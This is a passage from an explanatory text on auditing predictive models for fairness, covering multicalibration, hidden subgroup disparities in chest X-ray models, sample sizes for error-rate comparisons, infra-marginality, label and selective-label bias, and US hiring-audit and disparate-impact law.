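Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed another answer in 2018, called multicalibration. It requires a score to be calibrated, within a small tolerance $\alpha$, in every group on a long list, even when the groups overlap. If $g$ is a group and $b$ is a range of scores, the condition is

$$\big|\,E[\,Y-S \mid G=g,\ S\in b\,]\,\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } g \text{ and } b.$$

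A developer can achieve this by repeatedly auditing and correcting an existing model:

1. List the groups and divide the scores into ranges, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
2. For each group and range, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. Wherever the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Audit everything again, because a correction for women can upset the calibration for people over 60. Stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

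*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) adds a practical step in which the developer records each correction and later applies them all, in the same order, to new people's scores.

Suppose the 600 people in group A with a score of 0.8 are half women and half men, and 90% of the women default but only 70% of the men do. The score matches the average default rate for these 600 people, but it is too low for the women and too high for the men. The procedure raises the women's scores to 0.9 and lowers the men's to 0.7.

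The loop must end because each correction lowers the Brier score. If a correction shifts the scores of a share $q$ of all people by $d$, the Brier score on the data falls by $qd^2$. The 300 women are 15% of the lender's 2,000 applicants, so correcting their scores lowers it by 0.15 × 0.01, or 0.0015. Since the Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, there can be at most $1/(q\alpha^2)$ corrections, where $q$ is now the smallest share the developer audits. Multicalibration therefore improves the Brier score, whereas the lottery that equalized the lender's error rates made it worse.

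But multicalibration would not change any of the lender's decisions here, because scores of 0.7 and 0.9 are both above the 0.5 threshold for refusal. It makes scores accurate for more groups, but it doesn't equalize error rates.

It also takes a lot of data. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* uses ten ranges of scores and a tolerance of one percentage point. To measure a default rate near 50% that precisely, a lender would need about 9,600 people in a single range of a single group. In simulations in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), the estimation error shrank with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. That paper also tests whether developers who lack correct outcome labels can use less exact ones.

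*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) compares several methods and finds that the correction generally reduces the error further, but that ordinary training sometimes leaves little to correct. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, is an unreliable substitute. In a test on US census data in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), one standard method, isotonic regression, lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but another, Platt scaling, raised it to 0.41.

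### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Multicalibration still requires someone to list the groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to find them. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The algorithm then sorted the images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and visual features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. The algorithm did not use the diagnoses or the patients' records.

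Bissoto and colleagues compared these clusters with groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, body mass and the angle of the X-ray. Sensitivity here is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detects.

| Range across groups | Recorded attributes | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |
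| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |

Differences in how common enlarged hearts are could account for most of the spread in accuracy between clusters. Over the whole test set, the model detects 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly clears 94% of the other images. If both rates were the same in every cluster, accuracy would range from 0.61 × 0.47 + 0.39 × 0.94 = 0.65 in the cluster where 61% have the condition to 0.90 in the one where 8% do, which is only slightly narrower than the actual range.

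This arithmetic can't explain the spread in sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only among people who have the condition. Bissoto and colleagues therefore conclude that prevalence doesn't fully explain the differences between clusters. But their clusters depend partly on the model's predictions, and that alone can produce large differences. If we divided the lender's applicants in group A by their scores, the lender would catch every defaulter among the high scorers and none among the low scorers, and the AUC within each half would be 0.5. Neither result would be evidence of a fault in the model.

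The worst cluster looks much like that group of high scorers. The model flagged about 98% of its images, and 61% of them showed an enlarged heart. The published rates imply that the model's flags are right roughly 58% of the time over the whole test set, so a flag in this cluster is about as reliable as the model's flags overall. The same team's earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reports a more extreme cluster of 738 skin lesions, on which a model's accuracy was 5%. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the model must have flagged almost all of the benign ones.

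An experiment with altered X-rays is better evidence that the method can find real problems. Bissoto and colleagues added hospital tags and bright vertical lines to the training images, putting each mark mostly on images of patients with the disease so that the model would learn to rely on it. In the test images, the marks were equally common in sick and healthy patients. The method separated the four combinations of marks without any information about them and exposed performance gaps that an analysis of the lines alone had missed.

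In the real X-rays, the second-worst cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain may be due to chance. More immediately, a hospital could use the clusters to decide which images to send to a specialist, since it can assign a new image to a cluster before anyone knows the diagnosis. The clusters mostly reflected the type of image and the visible equipment, and matched demographic groups poorly, so they can't replace checks of the model's performance by sex or race.

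Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose a method that can search for groups in which a model performs differently, using only patients' recorded characteristics. It orders patients by a characteristic such as age and checks whether deaths accumulate along that order at the same pace as predicted risk. If the two diverge more than chance would explain, the method splits the patients at the point of greatest divergence and repeats the search within each part. When applied to six models that predict death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found that performance varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

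### How many cases an error rate needs

One of the X-ray clusters, made up largely of men with a high body mass, had a sensitivity of 10% with a margin of error of 10 points. Small groups often have margins this wide. If a model detects 40 of the 50 people in a group who have a disease, its measured detection rate is 80%, and the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}=0.11.$$

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way would take about 250 cases, and if 3% of people have the disease, a hospital would have to test more than 8,000 people from that group to find them. Comparing two groups takes even more cases. With 50 in each, a statistical test would detect a true difference between 80% and 70% only about one time in five.

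This formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The South African portraits in *Gender Shades* included only about 27 of lighter-skinned women, and Microsoft's product classified them all correctly. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, allows for a true error rate of up to one in eight.

Repeated measurements of the same people can also make a sample look larger than it is. The 9.9% figure for Black women in the British test comes from nearly 600 searches but only 60 women, and searches using photographs of the same woman tend to have the same result. The National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points, about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 15%.

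A test with few errors can miss a disparity. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) evaluates software that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. At a threshold of 55, three of the 401 volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups and classed the software as equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, there were more false alerts, the difference was significant, and the laboratory classed the software as not equitable. The higher threshold protects people, because with a watchlist of 18,000 only about one passer-by in 5,700 would set off a false alert. But such a low error rate doesn't show that errors are equally likely for everyone. The same caution applies to the Home Office's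 *Summary* (2025), which reports that an algorithm for a new national police service has settings with no significant demographic variation.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, which is finding gaps that don't exist. If a model treats everyone alike and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for this in either test. Its finding about Black women and Black men would probably remain significant after a correction, since the p-value is below 0.001. The overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, would not remain significant after a correction for even three comparisons. Corrections also make real gaps harder to detect, which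 benefits vendors that want to report no gaps.

The software package *meval* can do much of this work. Sutariya and Petersen built it because Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 lacked significance tests and many standard performance measures. It calculates confidence intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons. To test a gap between two groups, it shuffles people between them many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. It also replaces a common measure of calibration error that makes models look less well calibrated for small groups. Even if a score of 0.2 is exactly right, the observed rate among 50 people will typically differ from it by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance, compared with less than half a point among 5,000.

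However, its comparison can miss gaps because it sets women under 25 against men aged 25 and over, leaving out older women and younger men. In the gerrymandering example, it would compare women in A with men in B and find no gap, since both groups have a refusal rate of 40%. Bissoto and colleagues compare each group with everyone else, which would reveal a difference between 40% and 13%.

In one of Sutariya and Petersen's own tests, a model wrongly labeled some patients with abnormal chest X-rays as having no disease. The share of abnormal cases it mislabeled differed significantly between racial groups, although the AUC within each group did not. An audit that reported only AUC by group would not have shown this difference, nor would it show the cross-group errors that Kallus and Zhou measured.

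### What developers publish

Few developers of AI-assisted medical devices publish enough data to compare error rates between groups. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 1,247 such devices by May 2025. A 2024 review of AI-assisted devices by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited by Bissoto and colleagues, found that fewer than 4% came with any information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups, and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. Reporting error rates for each group is harder than stating who took part in a test, so the share of devices with published error rates by race is probably even lower.

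Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards in 2019 to make such reporting routine. A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model, describing its intended uses and its performance for different groups and combinations of groups. Many developers now publish model cards, but they decide what to include, and a card that gives only overall accuracy would not have revealed the gaps reported in *Gender Shades*.

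Even when an official test finds a disparity, those responsible for oversight may not hear about it. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, said the office had learned only the week before of bias in the police database's algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police forces had known of the bias and successfully lobbied to keep using the system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

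## When comparisons between groups mislead

Error rates can mislead even when they are precise for every group. A gap between groups can look like unfairness when it has another cause, and a test can show no gap because its data contain the same bias as the model.

### One threshold, unequal rates

Suppose police officers search every driver who seems at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. Among white drivers, some have a 1% chance of carrying it and the rest have a 75% chance. Among Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. Comparing only these success rates would suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, although they apply the same threshold to everyone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives this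 example. Economists call the problem infra-marginality because whether officers apply a double standard depends on how they treat drivers at the margin, close to the threshold, but a success rate averages over everyone above it.

Error rates have the same weakness. Suppose 500 more people from group A apply to the hypothetical lender, all with a score of 0.2. The lender approves them, and 400 repay. It treats its earlier applicants as before, but its false positive rate in A falls from 27.3% to 14.3%, because it now wrongly refuses 120 of 840 creditworthy applicants instead of 120 of 440. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a more troubling example. If police began arresting more Black people for minor drug offenses, and judges released them because they posed little risk of violence, the false positive rate for Black defendants would appear to improve even though the policy harmed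 Black people.

A comparison can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates would result if officers searched red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband was at least 30% and blue drivers whose chance was at least 35%, which would be discrimination against red drivers. But if risk varies more among blue drivers, the same rates could result from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. More data on the same rates would not show which explanation is true.

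Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test", which estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments and found that comparing success rates did give misleading results in practice. The test assumes a particular shape for the spread of risk and a simple pattern in how that spread varies by race and department, so its results may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

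Infra-marginality can explain a gap between groups without discrimination, but a model can still discriminate when everyone faces the same threshold, as the bank that scored people only by neighborhood did. Closing a gap is also weak evidence that a model is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants in the COMPAS data until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants, but the blurred scores were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57. In medicine, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalized models for scoring groups differently, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, and performance within the groups got worse almost everywhere.

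### Four ways groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which fairness criteria even the best possible model will fail. That model's scores are the true probabilities of the outcome given people's features. The criteria it fails depend on how the groups differ and on whether group membership is one of the features.

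| Kind of difference | What it means | Criterion guaranteed without group membership | Criterion guaranteed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The groups have different features, but the same features mean the same risk | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | The groups have similar features, but the same features mean different risks | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | A condition is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | Separation | Sufficiency |
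| Presentation shift | A condition is equally common in both groups, but looks different | Neither | Sufficiency |

Sufficiency means that people with equal scores have equal risk in both groups, and separation means that both groups have equal error rates. In covariate and outcome shift, the features help to cause the outcome, as smoking helps to cause heart disease. In label and presentation shift, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The best model is not guaranteed to perform equally well for both groups under any of these four kinds of shift.

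Under label shift, better information can create a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of another, and in both groups 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. A model that flags everyone with a cough misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in either group. But someone with a cough has an 89% chance of having the disease in the first group and a 47% chance in the second, so no single score for a cough can be right for both. A model that also uses group membership can give both scores correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags nobody in the second group and so misses every sick person there, even though accuracy in that group rises from 89% to 90%.

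To find out what accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population:

1. Choose a variable that might explain the gap, such as the features, the outcome or the score.
2. Weight each person by the probability that somebody with the same value of that variable belongs to the group.
3. Measure the model's performance in the weighted population.
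4. Subtract the result from the model's actual performance in the group. If the variable fully explains the gap, the difference should be about zero.

For the hypothetical lender, we can use the score as the variable. People who score 0.8 get a weight of 2/3, because 600 of the 900 belong to group A, and people who score 0.2 get a weight of 4/11. Weighting raises the false positive rate for all applicants from 17% to 27.3%, which is exactly the rate in A. The distribution of scores in A therefore fully explains its high rate.

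Such an explanation doesn't rule out a problem with the model. The neighborhood bank's calibrated scores would pass the same check. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership will pass a check that controls for the features, however badly the model predicts. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

They tested the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing under each kind of shift. As predicted, adding group membership improved the model except under covariate shift or when the features already revealed the group. They had built the data to match the definitions, so the test checks the theory but doesn't show which shifts occur in real life.

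They then used Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 and which low earners had public health insurance. For income, knowing people's race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly, and features such as occupation and working hours explained more of the gaps between groups. For insurance, this knowledge improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally didn't explain the gaps. An auditor could reasonably treat much of the income gap as covariate shift, but not the insurance gap.

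The analysis so far assumes that the data represent the people the model will judge. In another simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A person with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. An auditor whose test data had the same gaps would find both numbers correct.

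### Health costs in place of health

American hospitals use risk scores to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enroll in programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, about 200 million Americans a year receive such scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the scores that a widely used commercial algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

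The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and its predictions were about equally good for both races. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores. Infra-marginality can't explain these health differences, because they appear among patients with equal scores at the cutoff.

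This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

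The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, so no real algorithm could fully match it. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on different outcomes, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

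| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. By that standard, a developer who switched a model from predicting illness to predicting total cost would have improved it, even though the model would then find less illness and select about half as many Black patients. The argument that fairness reduces accuracy therefore assumes that the labels used to measure accuracy are correct.

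Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on health care claims data and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased outcome to predict.

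Some medical societies have instead removed race from their clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes how a panel of the American Thoracic Society recommended this for lung tests. Removing race would not have helped here, because the cost algorithm already excluded it.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Cost was a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Researchers call a systematic difference between the two "label bias". Tools that predict reoffending have this problem because courts record arrests and convictions, not the crimes people commit.

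Two hypothetical areas each have 1,000 former defendants. In each area, 500 of them have a long history of offending. Of these, 80% reoffend, compared with 20% of the others. Police arrest every reoffender in the first area but only half in the second. A model that predicts arrest from history alone, with a threshold of 0.5, flags everyone with a long history. It is 72.5% accurate at predicting arrest across the two areas, and 80% accurate at predicting crime in each. If the developer adds the area as a feature, the model stops flagging anyone in the second area, because even people with a long history have only a 40% chance of arrest there. Its overall accuracy at predicting arrest rises to 77.5%, but its accuracy at predicting crime in the second area falls to 50%. Everyone it flags now lives in the first area, although people in the two areas reoffend at the same rate.

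Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, derived a rule for when to leave a feature out of a model. Leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if its effect on the prediction is linear and if, among people alike in the model's other features, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Neighborhood may be correlated with them in this way. Of two people with equally long arrest records, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of crimes, but is still more likely to be arrested again.

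They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Nobody has a record of every crime, so they simulated the true outcome. Leaving out neighborhood improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The county's data can't show which is true.

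The health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released do include the true outcome, or at least a better measure of it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on that data to predict cost. The model that didn't use past spending or demographics found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the program had.

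How accurately arrests reflect who commits crimes depends on the offense. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches the mix that victims report, but that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offenses are more likely to be arrested than white people who do the same. Lenders have less trouble with proxies because missed payments are what they want to predict, but they see payments only from people who got a loan.

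### Outcomes seen only after a favorable decision

Courts, like lenders, see outcomes only for some people, since they can't observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also finds it in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

The easiest response is to test a model only on people with known outcomes, but research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) shows that such tests systematically misrepresent accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that credit analysts call this the "known good-bad" approach.

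Suppose loan officers approved 400 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 900 of 1,000 in another. An old model is right about 80% of people in both groups, whether or not the officers approved them. A new model is right about 85% of the approved applicants but only 50% of the rejected ones. A test on approved applicants shows an improvement from 80% to 85% in both groups. Across all applicants, the new model's accuracy is 81.5% in the second group, slightly better than the old model's, but only 64% in the first.

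Banks often try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. A common method is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. Coston and colleagues rely on a similar assumption to search for fairer credit models among those that perform about equally well. The assumption fails if loan officers acted on something that isn't in the file, such as an applicant's answers in an interview.

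De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. For example, if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, no released defendants are similar enough to compare with them. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the cases in which experts consistently agree. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but they may also agree because they share a prejudice.

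The decision can also change the outcome, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out. For instance, detention might make a person more likely to reoffend later, and no record shows what that person would have done if released.

### Patients whom doctors don't test

Medical data have a similar gap. Many models learn from test results, and developers commonly assume that untested patients are healthy and label them that way. Chang and colleagues call it "disparate censorship" when doctors test one group less often than another, and "undertesting" when they do so even though the groups' risk is the same.

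Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors test only 100 of them, and the hospital records the other 100 as healthy. A model that flags 160 of the ill patients and 80 healthy ones is 88% accurate. Measured against the hospital's records, it is 82% accurate, because 80 of its correct flags count as mistakes. A new model learns which patients doctors tend to test. It flags the same 80 healthy patients but only 80 of the ill ones, all of whom had a test. Its measured accuracy is higher than the first model's, at 90%, but its real accuracy is lower, at 80%. If doctors then use it to decide whom to test, they will keep missing the same patients.

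Undertesting doesn't always create a gap between groups. Chang and colleagues proved that it creates no gap in how well a model ranks patients when both groups have the same features and the same risks. In simulations where the groups had different features, the gap in AUC, a measure of ranking, grew as doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but stayed at 0.01 or less when they undertested the lower-risk group. The higher-risk group contains more of the ill patients, so undertesting it corrupts more labels.

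In MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records widely used in medical AI research, doctors ordered several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients than for white patients. This difference shows disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove that Black patients were undertested, because the two groups may have needed the tests at different rates.

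### What the remedies leave open

Better labels are the most direct remedy. The manufacturer of the cost algorithm removed most of the measured bias by changing what the model predicted, without using any new statistical technique. When the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample and using that sample to choose the model's features. But an improved label may still be a proxy. Patients usually need to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so a count of chronic conditions probably also misses more illness among people with poor access to care. The right label also depends on the program's purpose. Predicting chronic conditions makes sense if the sickest patients benefit most, while predicting avoidable costs may be better if the aim is to prevent emergencies.

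An auditor who states causal assumptions explicitly can work out which gaps to expect, and can sometimes use data to refute the assumptions. If race still improves predictions after the model has used all the other features, the groups don't differ by covariate shift alone. But data that fit an assumption don't prove it, because biased records can fit just as well. We can also know the cause of a gap without knowing whether to accept it. For example, if one group has more heart disease because its members have higher blood pressure, covariate shift may explain the gap completely, but the higher blood pressure may come from poor housing or poor medical care.

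Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer changes under different assumptions. If we assume nothing about the rejected applicants, the new lending model's accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 94% in the group where officers approved 400 people, and from 76.5% to 86.5% in the other. The range is wider for the group that officers rejected more often, which is the group an auditor would most want to know about. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to evaluate models when decision-makers may have acted on unrecorded information. Such methods can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much approved and rejected applicants differ, but the data can't show whether that limit is right.

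A wide range is sometimes enough to act on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows how to find cases where, whatever the missing outcomes are, a single alternative model would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates.

Outcomes gathered after deployment can fill gaps in the old records if someone arranges to observe them. The hypothetical lender could approve a random 5% of the 900 people it would normally refuse. It would make 45 extra loans, and about 36 of those borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. A hospital could more easily test a random sample of patients whom doctors would not have tested. Few courts would release high-risk defendants at random, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that human decisions already vary considerably by chance, and that researchers can use this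 variation to estimate what would have happened under a different decision.

New data can reinforce an old mistake if none of it is collected at random. If police patrol the places where a model predicts crime, they will record more crime there, and the next test will seem to confirm the model. Even if a court released defendants at random, it would learn only which ones police arrested again, not which ones committed a crime.

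## Testing hiring tools when the correct answer is unknown

An employer that hires 20 of 1,000 applicants learns only how those 20 perform, so it can't tell how many good workers its screening tool rejected, or whether the tool rejected more of them in one group than in another. This problem, called selective labels, also affects lenders and courts, but it is worse for employers because they reject nearly everyone. Even their records on the people they hired are doubtful, since the recorded outcome is often a manager's rating, which may reflect the manager's prejudice.

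Auditors therefore rely mostly on two tests that don't require outcome data. The first compares the share of each group that a tool selects. In the second, auditors give the tool the same application twice, changing only the applicant's apparent race or sex. Roughly, the first tests for disparate impact and the second for disparate treatment.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A tool fails if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

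Suppose a tool puts forward 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio is 75%, so the tool fails. It would have passed with 64 women. The ratio doesn't reflect the number of applicants, which matters a great deal, as the last column shows. That column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated men and women alike.

| Men put forward | Women put forward | Ratio | Result | Probability by chance |
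|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 75% | Fails | 74% |
| 80 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 75% | Fails | About 5% |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 3,300 of 10,000 | 82.5% | Passes | Practically zero |

With 20 men and 20 women, the four-fifths rule is close to useless. If a tool gave every applicant the same 40% chance of selection, one sex's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's 55% of the time. With 200 of each, that would happen about 7% of the time. At a large employer, the rule can instead miss a gap that isn't due to chance, since a tool can pass with a ratio of 82.5% while putting forward 700 fewer women than men.

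The rule also does not account for qualifications. Suppose the job requires a nursing license, which 160 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women hold. A tool that selects half the license holders of each sex selects 80 men and 50 women, a ratio of 62.5%, and fails. Now suppose that 80 men and 160 women hold the license. A tool that selects every licensed man and half the licensed women selects 80 of each, a ratio of 100%, and passes. Comparing only license holders would correct both results, provided the job really needs the license.

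### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to report this ratio if they use an automated tool for hiring or promotion. They must get an independent audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The audits must include ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they don't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 50% can keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

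For tools that give scores, the rules count an applicant as selected if the score is above the median. That can hide a gap among the top scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 100%. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 90 of those are men, women's interview rate is 11% of men's.

Few employers published audit reports at first. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law lets employers judge whether their tool influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider therefore can't easily tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

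In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had misrouted complaints and reviewed the published audits only superficially, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the city has opened investigations on its own initiative and issued its first real fines. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but the audits will still contain no error rates.

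### Disparate-impact law in December 2026

A low ratio has never been enough to prove discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on discrimination at work. The case goes through three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
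3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Qualifications are considered at the second step. The Supreme Court first recognized this kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

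In April 2024, federal agencies declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing discrimination law covers automated systems. The statement cites guidance on disparate impact and AI from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

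The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, June 9, 2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. On this reading, a disparate impact matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. An employer's practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. A vendor could probably meet the business-purpose standard by showing that its scores predict almost anything an employer reasonably cares about.

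The worry about pressure has a basis in fact. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated against them. But the office's solution is hard to apply to predictive models. The office regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That seems to cover an employer that picks one of two equally accurate models because it is less discriminatory. Yet the office also expects plaintiffs to show that an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact exists, and an employer that adopted that alternative to reduce the impact would apparently also be at fault.

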